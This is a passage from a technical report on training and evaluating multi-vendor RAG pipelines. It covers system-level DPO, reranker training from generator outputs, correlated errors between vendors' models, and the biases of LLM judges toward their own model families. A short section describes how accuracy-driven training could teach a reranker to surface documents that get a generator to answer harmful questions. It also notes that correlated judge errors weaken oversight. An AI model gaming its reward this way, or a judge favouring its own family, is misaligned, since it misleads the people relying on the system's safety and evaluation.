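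### Why ordinary training stops between components

Software trains a single neural network by working backwards from the error in its output to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would affect that error. This method needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output, and top-k retrieval doesn't allow that. Suppose k is three, the third-ranked chunk has a similarity of 0.80 and this year's guide has 0.79. Raising the guide's similarity to 0.795 leaves the prompt unchanged, but raising it to 0.801 replaces the third chunk with the guide. Text causes the same difficulty, because a model either writes a word or doesn't. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, concludes that systems built from such parts need different training methods.

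One solution is to choose documents at random during training, with better odds for higher scores. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG*, do this with the rule

P(document) = e^(score/α) / sum of e^(score/α) over the candidates

where α controls how random the choice is. If α is 0.01 and only the two chunks above compete for the last place, the guide gets it 27% of the time. Raising its similarity to 0.795 increases that to 38%. A small change in the embedder now has a small effect on the average quality of the answers, so training can tell which direction is better.

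Researchers have trained retrievers and generators together in roughly this way for years. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the practical difficulties: the search index goes out of date as the embedder changes, only the top-k documents provide any signal, and training is unstable unless the retriever is already good.

### Preference training for one model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a single language model on people's choices. Each example has a question x, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For any answer z, let

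g = log [p(z | x) / q(z | x)]

where p is the probability that the model gives the answer now and q is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average over all examples of

L = −log σ(β × (g_preferred − g_rejected))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), and β is a positive constant. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. At the start, p equals q, so both g values are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer 50% more likely and halves the probability of the rejected answer, then with β at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.46.

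### System-level DPO

Wang and colleagues extended DPO to systems with several models. They draw the system as a graph in which each node is a text or image and each arrow shows what a model reads to produce it. The arrows may not form loops. In their simplest system, a drafting model reads the question x and writes a draft y, and a revising model reads both and writes the answer z. The probability of the whole run is

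p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) × p₂(z | x, y)

where p₁ belongs to the drafting model and p₂ to the revising model. People still compare only final answers, but the training data also record the draft behind each one. For each run, let

a = log [p₁(y | x) / q₁(y | x)]

b = log [p₂(z | x, y) / q₂(z | x, y)]

where q₁ and q₂ are the frozen copies. The loss is again an average over all pairs of runs:

L = −log σ(β × [(a + b)_preferred − (a + b)_rejected])

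Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each model has its own term and no gradient has to pass through the text between them. In a RAG pipeline, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, y would be the list of documents, p₁ the retriever's probability of choosing that list, and p₂ the generator's probability of writing the answer.

The method doesn't identify which model was responsible for the preferred answer. If the revising model turned a poor draft into that answer, minimizing the loss makes the poor draft more likely too. Only many comparisons with varied drafts can average out this error.

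Wang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the method matches people's preferences exactly, in the sense that

(how often people prefer A to B) / (how often they prefer B to A) = (p(A | x) / p(B | x))^β

If 80% of people prefer A and β is 1, the system gives answer A four times as often as B. The proof assumes that the frozen copies assign equal probability to all outputs and that every combination of draft and answer can appear in the data. It also implies that the ideal drafting model writes every possible draft equally often, because the ideal revising model can produce a good answer from any of them. A generator can't produce a good answer from documents that don't contain it, so the theorem is of little help in training a retriever.

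The experiments are better evidence. In one, Llama 3 8B wrote three captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew them, and an automatic scorer checked whether a quality such as brightness increased from picture to picture. In the other, two copies of a small Qwen model drafted and revised answers, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the preferred answers in a public dataset.

| Models trained | Picture sets in the right order | Answers judged better than the dataset's |
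|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 12.8% |
| Only the caption writer or drafting model | 65% | 16.0% |
| Only the image generator or revising model | 38% | 18.1% |
| Both together | 73% | 19.8% |

Training both Qwen models separately with ordinary DPO gave 16.6%. The differences between the Qwen systems are small on a test of only 193 questions. Training both models together gained 1.7 percentage points, or about three questions, over training only the revising model. The picture results are clearer, but generating four sets and keeping the one with the best score got 67% in the right order without any training. An integrator without access to any weights could do the same with answers if it had a reliable way to score them.

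### What a closed interface prevents

Changing a model requires access to its weights, so an integrator can't apply the full method to a generator it rents. Two vendors could in principle apply it together without sharing their weights. Each model's gradient depends on the other model only through the values of a or b, so the vendors could exchange those numbers and each update their own model. Wang and colleagues ran all the models themselves and didn't try this.

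An integrator that controls only the retriever can still use part of the method. If the generator stays fixed, p₂ always equals q₂, so b is log 1, or 0, and the generator drops out of the loss. The integrator then needs only a record of the documents behind each answer and people's choices between answers, not the generator's probabilities.

Most existing preference datasets don't include the steps behind an answer. For those, Wang and colleagues add up the drafts that could have led to it:

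p(z | x) = sum over drafts y of p₁(y | x) × p₂(z | x, y)

They approximate the sum with two likely but different drafts. This approximation still includes p₂, even if the generator never changes. An integrator would have to know how likely the generator was to write exactly this answer from each draft, which a text-only interface can't provide.

### Training the retriever on the generator's answers

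Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, trained an embedder to suit a language model they couldn't change. They retrieved 20 documents for each passage of text and measured the probability OpenAI's GPT-3 Curie assigned to the correct continuation when given each document. Then they trained the embedder to give higher scores to the documents that made the correct continuation more likely. Every 3,000 training steps they recomputed the document vectors, because the old ones no longer matched the embedder. The method needs the language model's probabilities, even though they called the model a black box.

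A newer method needs only the text of the answers. Chang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment*, trained a reranker for questions about images, with the generator frozen. For each training question:

1. The reranker picks its ten best documents.
2. The generator answers the question with one document at a time.
3. The first document that leads to a correct answer becomes the positive example, and the first that leads to a wrong answer becomes the negative one.
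4. Training raises the positive document's score until it is at least 0.2 above the negative one's.

If all ten documents lead to correct answers, or all to wrong ones, the question is skipped. Chang and colleagues compared this with choosing the examples by the probability of the correct answer, as *REPLUG* does. The table shows accuracy on two question sets, VQA-X and A-OKVQA.

| Generator | Training signal | VQA-X | A-OKVQA |
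|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | None | 94.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Probability of the correct answer | 95.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Correct or wrong answers | 96.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | None | 90.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Probability of the correct answer | 92.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Correct or wrong answers | 94.8% | 84.7% |

The signal that needs less access worked better in all four comparisons. A document can make the correct answer more probable without making the generator choose it. But the comparisons used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which software can grade easily. A support assistant's answers are longer, and an integrator would need people or a judge to grade them.

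A correct answer also doesn't prove that the document helped, since the generator may have known the answer already. *s3* (2025) deals with this by training a search model on the improvement over an ordinary search:

reward = accuracy with the search model's documents − accuracy with the ordinary top-k

If the generator answers correctly either way, the reward is zero.

Training an embedder usually means rebuilding the index, but Zhang, Qin and colleagues change only how the embedder processes queries, so the stored document vectors stay valid. They used the overlap between the generated and correct answers as the reward, and report better answers across several pipelines and datasets. An integrator could try this with voyage-4-nano, whose weights are public, and keep document vectors from a larger Voyage 4 model, because the two models' vectors are compatible.

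### Adapters, local rewards and prompts

An integrator that rents both the retriever and the generator can train a third model, called an adapter, to sit between them. Chang and colleagues describe a large one, BGM, that selects and reorganises the retrieved documents before the generator reads them. It learns partly from the quality of the final output. Zhang, Qin and colleagues point out that adapters are generally inexpensive to train and work with many models, but they add a step to every query and can't restore a document that the retriever missed.

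Another approach, *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025), trains a local reward for each component that predicts how much the component's output will help the whole system. To train it, *Optimas* runs the system up to that component, samples two outputs and finishes the run several times from each. The output with the better average result becomes the preferred example. The integrator can then improve each component against its local reward, by training weights where it has them and otherwise by changing prompts or settings such as k.

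Local rewards scored the better of two outputs higher 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, used as a judge and given 20 examples, picked the better output 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. An integrator therefore shouldn't assume that a judge can tell which intermediate output is better just by reading it. Local rewards also become outdated whenever another component changes, so Wu and colleagues keep updating them and accept a change only if it improves the whole system on a small set of test questions.

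Changing only the prompts works with any closed model, but the results are uneven. Wu and colleagues compared *Optimas* with DSPy, which searches for better instructions and examples, and TextGrad, which revises prompts using a language model's written criticism. On a RAG system for questions that require several documents, the scores for overlap with the correct answer were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
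| No optimisation | 33.8 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 |
| DSPy | 44.9 |
| *Optimas* | 50.5 |

Of the five systems in the study, *Optimas* improved all five, DSPy three and TextGrad one. Optimising the RAG system took about 2,000 full runs with each method.

The methods differ mainly in what they need from the generator:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| System-level DPO, all models | Every model | Weights |
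| System-level DPO, generator fixed | Retriever | Text, plus a record of the documents used |
| *REPLUG* | Embedder | Probability of a given text |
| Chang and colleagues | Reranker | Text |
| BGM | Adapter | Text |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompts, settings and any available weights | Text |
| DSPy and TextGrad | Prompts | Text |

### Do the gains survive a new generator?

A retriever trained for one generator may suit another less well. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for passages that turned a model's wrong answer into a right one, using Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen 3. Each model answered best with its own set of these passages, next best with passages people had chosen, and worst with another model's set. On questions from Google searches, Llama answered 36% correctly without passages, 70% with the passages people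 chose and 80% with its own set.

The experiment favours each model's own set, because Zhang, Bi and colleagues built that set by checking which passages helped the model on the same questions the experiment used. A passage also can't count as useful to a model that already knew the answer, so one model's set can lack passages that another model needs. The ranking still suggests human relevance labels are a safer basis for training if the integrator expects to change generators. Switching within a family may do less harm, since the Qwen models' sets overlapped more with each other than with Llama's.

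*REPLUG* gives a more hopeful result. Shi and colleagues trained their embedder only on Curie's probabilities, but it helped all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested. Retrieval improved the models' text prediction by about 5% on average with the original embedder and about 8% with the trained one. But OpenAI built all eight models, and they are now very old.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, Song, Long and Chang (2026) trained a reranker and Llama 3 8B together, then swapped the original models back in one at a time. Both models received the same reward, 1 if the response contained the correct answer and 0 otherwise. During training the generator read only one document per question, so the credit for a correct answer went to that document. The table shows accuracy on four sets of questions.

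| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.8% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 49.7% |
| Trained | Original | 66.3% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Original | Trained | 70.1% | 69.8% | 80.8% | 56.1% |
| Trained | Trained | 71.3% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 58.3% |

The trained reranker was almost no better than the original reranker when paired with the original generator. The trained generator kept more than three quarters of the average gain when paired with the original reranker. Song and colleagues suggest that joint training taught the generator to depend less on the order of its documents, which left the reranker less to learn. If an integrator and a vendor trained their components together this way and the vendor then retired the generator, the integrator would lose nearly all of the benefit.

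### Accuracy is not safety

None of these experiments measured whether training components together makes a system refuse harmful requests more reliably. Wang and colleagues tested the order of pictures and general preferences between answers. Wu and colleagues state that their method doesn't weaken existing safeguards, but their main experiments measure only task performance.

The better evidence on safety and values comes from studies that changed one component. Kim and colleagues reduced political and gender bias by adjusting an embedder, and Zhan and colleagues nearly eliminated a search agent's harmful answers by training the model that searched and answered. Neither study trained a separate retriever and generator together.

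Training for accuracy could make a pipeline less safe. Suppose the training set includes a harmful question that the generator refuses to answer when given most documents but answers correctly when given one. Chang and colleagues' procedure would label that document as the positive example, and the reranker would learn to favor documents that lead the generator to answer harmful questions. An integrator could try to prevent this by counting a refusal as the correct response to such questions, but nobody has tested how well that works.

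A system also learns the quirks of whatever measure it is trained on. In one of Wu and colleagues' systems, the overlap score penalised extra words, so the local reward came to favour short answers, and the new prompt then limited their length. A support assistant trained this way might leave out a warning that the customer needs.

### Train one component or all of them?

Joint training gave the best results in both of Wang and colleagues' experiments and in all four of Song and colleagues' comparisons. But training one well-chosen component often achieved most of the gain. In a system with a caption writer and an image generator, training both gained 41 percentage points, training only the caption writer gained 33, and training only the image generator gained 6. If an integrator can train only one component, the gain therefore depends on whether that component limits the system's performance.

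The evidence for RAG pipelines is mixed. Song and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from training the generator, which integrators often rent. Chang and colleagues gained 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points by training only the reranker. Song and colleagues' results don't rule out a similar gain, because when they trained the reranker alone, they used Llama's relevance labels as the training signal instead of the success of the final answers.

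An integrator that rents its generator can reasonably start by training the reranker, since this requires only the generator's text and doesn't involve rebuilding the index. It should keep the training questions and the original reranker so that, when the vendor replaces the generator, it can compare the original and trained rerankers with the new model and repeat the training if the gain has disappeared. Training the retriever can't repair every unsafe answer, though. An and colleagues found that most of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers occurred when the retrieved documents were safe.

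## Would buying every component from one vendor help?

An integrator that bought its embedder, reranker and generator from one company would avoid separate ownership and remove some obstacles to testing and training. But in a direct comparison on legal questions, models from the same vendor worked no better together than models from different vendors. Related models also tend to share errors, so one is less likely to catch another's mistake. Mixing vendors only partly solves this, because the leading companies' models also make many of the same errors.

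### What one vendor could fix

A company that owns all three models can inspect each of them and the interfaces between them. It can train the embedder on the generator's mistakes, because it has the weights of both. It can test new versions together before releasing them, and it doesn't need another company's permission to run harmful questions through the pipeline.

The integrator benefits only if the vendor does these things. Google sells all three kinds of model, but its default reranker can still change on its own, and its two embedders need separate indexes. An integrator that rents three Google models has no more access to their weights than one that rents from three companies.

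The integrator would still supply the corpus, the prompt and the value of k, so the vendor couldn't test the finished product in advance. Buying from one vendor also wouldn't stop components from interacting badly, as R1 and G1 did in the hospital example.

### Matched and mixed pipelines on legal questions

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tested two generators with three embedders on 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and kept the rest of the pipeline the same.

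| Generator | Embedder's vendor | Correct answers | Answers the retrieved passages support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Google | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | OpenAI | 76% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | OpenAI | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Google | 73% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Isaacus | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Isaacus | 93% | 97% |

The first four rows allow a fair comparison, because each of the four models appears once in a matched pair and once in a mixed pair, so their individual strengths cancel out:

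same vendor: (75 + 76) / 2 = 75.5% correct

different vendors: (77 + 73) / 2 = 75.0% correct

For answers supported by the passages, the averages are 89.5% and 89.0%. With only 100 questions, a real difference of about six points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The best embedder came from a third company, Isaacus, which specialises in legal AI. Switching to it would raise a Google-only pipeline from 75% to 95% correct and an OpenAI-only pipeline from 76% to 93%. Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, so an outside group should repeat their test, but the result illustrates what an integrator might give up by refusing to mix vendors.

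Some models worked better together than others. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 cut the share of supported answers by 9 or 10 points with OpenAI's and Google's embedders, but made no clear difference with Isaacus's. Knowing which company made each model would not have helped an integrator predict this.

### When one component has to catch another's mistakes

An embedder and a generator do different jobs, so they can't make quite the same error. Shared errors matter more when one component is supposed to check another, for example when a second language model reviews the generator's answer before the customer sees it.

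Suppose the generator and the checker are each wrong about 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together, the rate is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.6, this gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The correlated checker would miss almost two in three of the generator's errors, compared with one in ten for the independent checker. Testing each model alone would give the same 10% error rate in both cases.

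### Are different vendors' models independent?

A correlation of 0.6 is close to what researchers have measured between leading models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known right answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be.

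The table puts the measured correlations into the formula, again assuming that each model errs 10% of the time.

| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0 | 1.0% |
| A frontier model and a small open one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Two frontier models from different vendors | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |

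The small open models look like the best ones to pair with here, but they were right only about 66% of the time, so a checker built from one would make many errors.

On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation between models' errors was 0.60 among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and 0.32 among the three Gemini models. The lower figure may reflect the Gemini models' lower average accuracy rather than a benefit of using one vendor, since less accurate models tend to share fewer errors. But the result does show that buying from three companies doesn't guarantee independent judgments. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the votes of the three companies' models carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes.

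Larger surveys of older models had similar results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. After controlling for accuracy, this agreement was only 2.2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. Accuracy had a larger effect, and the most accurate models agreed on their errors most. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company has announced any link between the two models.

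*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models when comparing only models from different developers. Overlapping training data could explain it, but neither study establishes the cause. The measured size of the problem also depends on how often independent models would be expected to fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that two models may fail together because a question is hard, so a measure that ignores difficulty can exaggerate how alike they are. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as judged by the small open models, the correlation between frontier models barely changed on the first dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety dataset.

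### Does mixing still help?

Even imperfectly independent models can make better checkers than close relatives. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, with one model solving each problem and another accepting or rejecting the solution. They measured

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

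Lu and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when only the answers a checker accepts are kept. If 70% of a generator's answers are correct and 85% of the accepted ones are correct, the gain is 15 points. The gain was generally smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. However, one vendor can build several families. The study counted Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 as separate families, so an integrator might get some of the benefit while still buying from one vendor.

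*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares mixed-vendor and single-vendor teams on medical diagnosis. Three language models discussed each case as doctors while a fourth supervised. The mixed team used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 498 cases of rare disease, its first diagnosis was correct 39.3% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best single-vendor team. On 165 other difficult cases, it got 60 right, one more than the best single-vendor team.

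Each single-vendor team consisted of three copies of one model, so the advantage of mixing may come from using different models rather than different companies. Three copies could even do worse than one. Gemini alone got 37.6% of the rare diseases right, and three Geminis got 36.6%. Mixing also carries a risk that Yuan and colleagues call a consensus trap. A model that starts with the right diagnosis may give it up because the other two agree on a wrong one.

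A RAG pipeline has less to gain from this kind of diversity because its three models don't all attempt the same task. The case for mixing vendors is strongest for a checker, a safety filter or a judge.

### The judge is a component too

An integrator that buys everything from one vendor may also use that vendor's model as its judge. The integrator chooses which pipeline to deploy based on the judge's scores, and those scores may favour answers from the vendor's other models.

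This preference is hard to measure because Qwen's answers might actually be better than the others a Qwen judge sees. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. The study used four families of open models and 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

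If two generators are five points apart, a preference of this size could reverse their ranking. The preference persisted when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for people's ratings of the answers. Familiarity may partly explain it, because a judge can predict its own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%. The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time.

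A judge can also favour models that merely make similar mistakes to its own. Without a reference answer, it relies on its own knowledge, so it marks an error as correct if it would have made the same one. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion version's answers correct, and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which need no judge, Llama did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

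Newer evidence is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding who wrote the answers made little difference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in the scores of answers from Llama, Qwen or the Indian model Sarvam. A preference also does not always decide the result. In Butler and Butler's study, GPT-5.2 was the judge and scored Gemini slightly higher than itself.

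An outside judge avoids the most obvious conflict, but adding more judges helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. An integrator therefore also needs people to grade some answers, to find out which errors its judges share.

### When the reranker and the judge are related

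Evaluating search can become circular because a reranker and a relevance judge both assess whether a document fits a query. If a reranker wrongly places a troubleshooting guide above a configuration guide and the same model then acts as judge, it will probably label the troubleshooting guide relevant, and the evaluation will count the mistake as a success.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) adapted eight rerankers from three families to act as judges. Each one graded the results of BM25 alone and of BM25 followed by each reranker. The judges tended to give the highest scores to their own rankings, then to those of rerankers from the same family. For example, the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA ranked itself first and the 13-billion version second, while the larger model reversed the order.

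Judges based on RankLLaMA and monoT5 also sometimes scored an unrelated family, the Rank1 rerankers, close to plain BM25, although Rank1 was well ahead under human labels. An integrator who used one of these judges to choose a reranker could reject a good model from another vendor.

The error can be large. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a search system that included a language-model judge. An automatic judge gave the system 0.81, while human assessors gave it 0.63. These experiments used research models, so they don't show how much a commercial vendor's judge would favour the same vendor's reranker. An integrator can check this by having people label the top results for a sample of its queries.

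The choice of judge could also hide the retriever's preference for machine-written text. A judge with the same preference may score a retriever higher for choosing a machine-written summary over an engineer's guide.

### An experiment on safety and bias

The legal and medical comparisons measured answer quality, so they can't show whether single-vendor pipelines are safer or less biased. To find out, researchers could take three vendors that each sell an embedder, a reranker and a generator, and build a pipeline from every combination. Of the 27 pipelines, three would use a single vendor, 18 would use two and six would use all three.

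Every pipeline would use the same corpus, prompt and k. The questions would include harmful requests, harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and questions like Kim and Springer's on gender and politics. People would grade a sample of the answers, since a model used as a judge might be related to some of the models being tested. The researchers could then estimate how much each model raises or lowers the rate of harmful answers on average, and test whether the single-vendor pipelines do better than expected from those averages. Comparing the three single-vendor pipelines with the other 24 would be less informative, because it wouldn't show whether a vendor's models work well together or whether some pairings across companies work just as well.

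A single test would miss any benefit from coordinated updates, so the researchers should repeat it for a year, using each vendor's current default versions. They would also need more than three vendors to draw a general conclusion, because one company with unusually well-matched models could produce the whole effect.

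## When an answer is wrong, which component is at fault?

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the integrator has to work out which component to fix and, if the components come from different vendors, which vendor to call. Identifying the component or step that caused a wrong or harmful output is called failure attribution. The usual method is to check whether the retriever found the evidence the answer needed. This settles many simple cases, but the result can depend on how evaluators define sufficient evidence, and the method works badly when either of two components could have prevented the mistake.

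### Was the evidence in the prompt?

The common rule has two parts:

needed evidence missing from the prompt → the retriever is at fault

needed evidence in the prompt, but the answer is wrong → the generator is at fault

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to label errors on questions about financial reports and databases for which the required evidence was already known. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a version for live systems that uses two scores, faithfulness and context recall. Context recall measures how much of the necessary information the retrieved chunks contain. Low context recall means a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness score. Adequate recall with low faithfulness means a generation failure. If both scores are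 adequate, the reference answer or the judge may be wrong, and a person should review the case.

In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, an insurance officer asks whether a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (a water heater, in Indian usage), and the assistant wrongly says that it does. Either the exclusion clause never reached the generator, or the generator contradicted it. Darapaneni and colleagues tested their rule for assigning fault on 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. It attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undecided, and matched the known cause 91% of the time. The simulation doesn't show how well the rule works on a real pipeline, where a judge has to estimate both of the scores it uses.

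In a multi-vendor pipeline, "the retriever" can mean several companies' components, so the integrator has to look further. Suppose the support assistant gives last year's default timeout, and the integrator looks for this year's configuration guide at each stage:

| Last place the current guide appears | Possible causes | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The corpus lacks the page | Integrator |
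| The corpus | Chunking, an access filter, a rewritten query, the embedder | Integrator, embedder's vendor |
| The 100 candidates | The reranker, or a k that is too small | Reranker's vendor, integrator |
| The prompt | The generator, its instructions, the other documents | Generator's vendor, integrator |

The integrator appears in every row, so finding the stage doesn't by itself show that a vendor's model caused the error.

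Evaluators also disagree about what counts as enough evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from it. An integrator can apply this test without knowing the correct answer, so it works on live queries. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases. But a plausible answer can be false. If the prompt contains only last year's guide and the generator answers "60 seconds", the documents are sufficient under this definition and the generator is at fault. Under Li, Wu and colleagues' definition, the retriever is at fault for the same answer because the current guide is missing.

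### Documents that conflict or distract

Suppose the prompt contains both guides and the generator uses the old one. The generator is at fault under the common rule, since the correct evidence was in the prompt. But the integrator left the old guide in the corpus, and the retriever ranked it highly. If neither guide gives a date or version, no generator could tell which is current. Joren and colleagues count contradictory documents as insufficient, which would move the fault back to the retriever.

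*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a study in which 57% of web queries retrieved paragraphs that contradicted each other. It also finds that methods for resolving conflicts between retrieved documents and the model's own knowledge work well either when the documents are right or when they are wrong, but not in both cases. An integrator that tells its generator to trust the documents has therefore accepted some errors when the documents are wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) defines how a generator should respond to each type of conflict, which gives evaluators a standard for judging its responses.

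A document can also mislead without contradicting anything. Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, a generator might be distracted by a passage that gives the birth date of his son Robert. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model one irrelevant passage and telling it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines, given the query and the passage)

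Amiraz and colleagues scored irrelevant passages by how likely a model was to answer from them instead of declining, so a passage scores 0.7 if the model would decline 30% of the time. Passages with higher scores reduced accuracy more, even when the prompt also contained the correct passage. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker made the ones in the top five even more distracting. The researchers suggest that an irrelevant passage the retriever ranks highly is also likely to mislead the generator.

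A different retriever might prevent such an error by leaving the passage out, and a different generator might prevent it by ignoring the passage. When Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on distracting passages, its accuracy was up to 7.5% higher than after training on ordinary retrieval data. The common rule assigns all of these errors to the generator, even if replacing the reranker would be the easier fix.

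### A query that changed before the search

Many pipelines have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) tested this with a small Mistral model on 648 financial questions. With one embedder, rewriting made the search results worse for 225 questions and better for 122. Averaged over four versions of two embedders, NDCG@10 fell by 9.0%.

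One user asked whether they could transfer stock into a Roth IRA, a US retirement account. The model changed "transfer" to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer", and NDCG@10 for that question fell from 1 to 0. In another case, the model added "in e-commerce platforms" to a question about personal finance.

In both cases the evidence was missing, so the retriever is at fault under the common rule, even though it never received the user's question. An integrator can check the rewrite by searching again with the original wording. If the right page comes back, the rewrite contributed to the failure. The embedder may have contributed too, because it is meant to match meanings rather than exact words, and a better one might have found the page anyway. Removing the rewriting step isn't always the right fix. On a collection of COVID-19 research, rewriting raised NDCG@10 by 5.1%,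 partly because it replaced names such as "2019-nCOV" with the name most papers use.

Search agents repeatedly write new queries, which can drift from the user's question. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found that one agent's queries stayed close to the question for the first few searches but drifted from the third onwards. Once a search had missed the right documents, the final answer was rarely correct. *Fishing for Answers* (2025) gives an example in which someone asked about recovering housing-fund contributions three years after leaving a company, but the model searched for time limits on withdrawals. In an agent, the model that writes the queries is often also the generator, so an apparent retrieval failure can start with the generator vendor's model.

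### Should the generator have declined?

A generator without the necessary evidence can still avoid a wrong answer by declining to answer. Li, Wu and colleagues ignore this possibility and label every case with missing evidence as a failure outside the generator's control. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists failure to decline as a generation error. In one of its examples, the documents covered a company's activities in 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model concluded that no fundraising had taken place. The 2025 paper's scheme would assign this error to the generator, while Li, Wu and colleagues' scheme would assign it to the retriever.

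Retrieval can make a generator less willing to decline to answer. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Both models are now old, but the result shows why a retriever's vendor might object to taking all the blame for missing evidence. Declining whenever the documents are insufficient would also sacrifice some correct answers, since the models in that study answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly.

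The integrator's instructions can cause the opposite mistake. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed a generator to answer only from the documents. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the generator answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents but "Not enough information" with them. The retriever had missed the evidence and the generator had withheld an answer it could give without documents, but it was following the integrator's prompt. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the generator declined to answer in all 147 runs. Overall, it was about six points more accurate without documents than with retrieved ones, although the test without documents necessarily used a different instruction.

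Before assigning fault, an integrator therefore has to decide what the generator should do when the evidence is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) sets a demanding standard, replacing the correct fact in a relevant passage with a plausible false one and requiring the generator to decline to answer.

### Why error counts don't transfer

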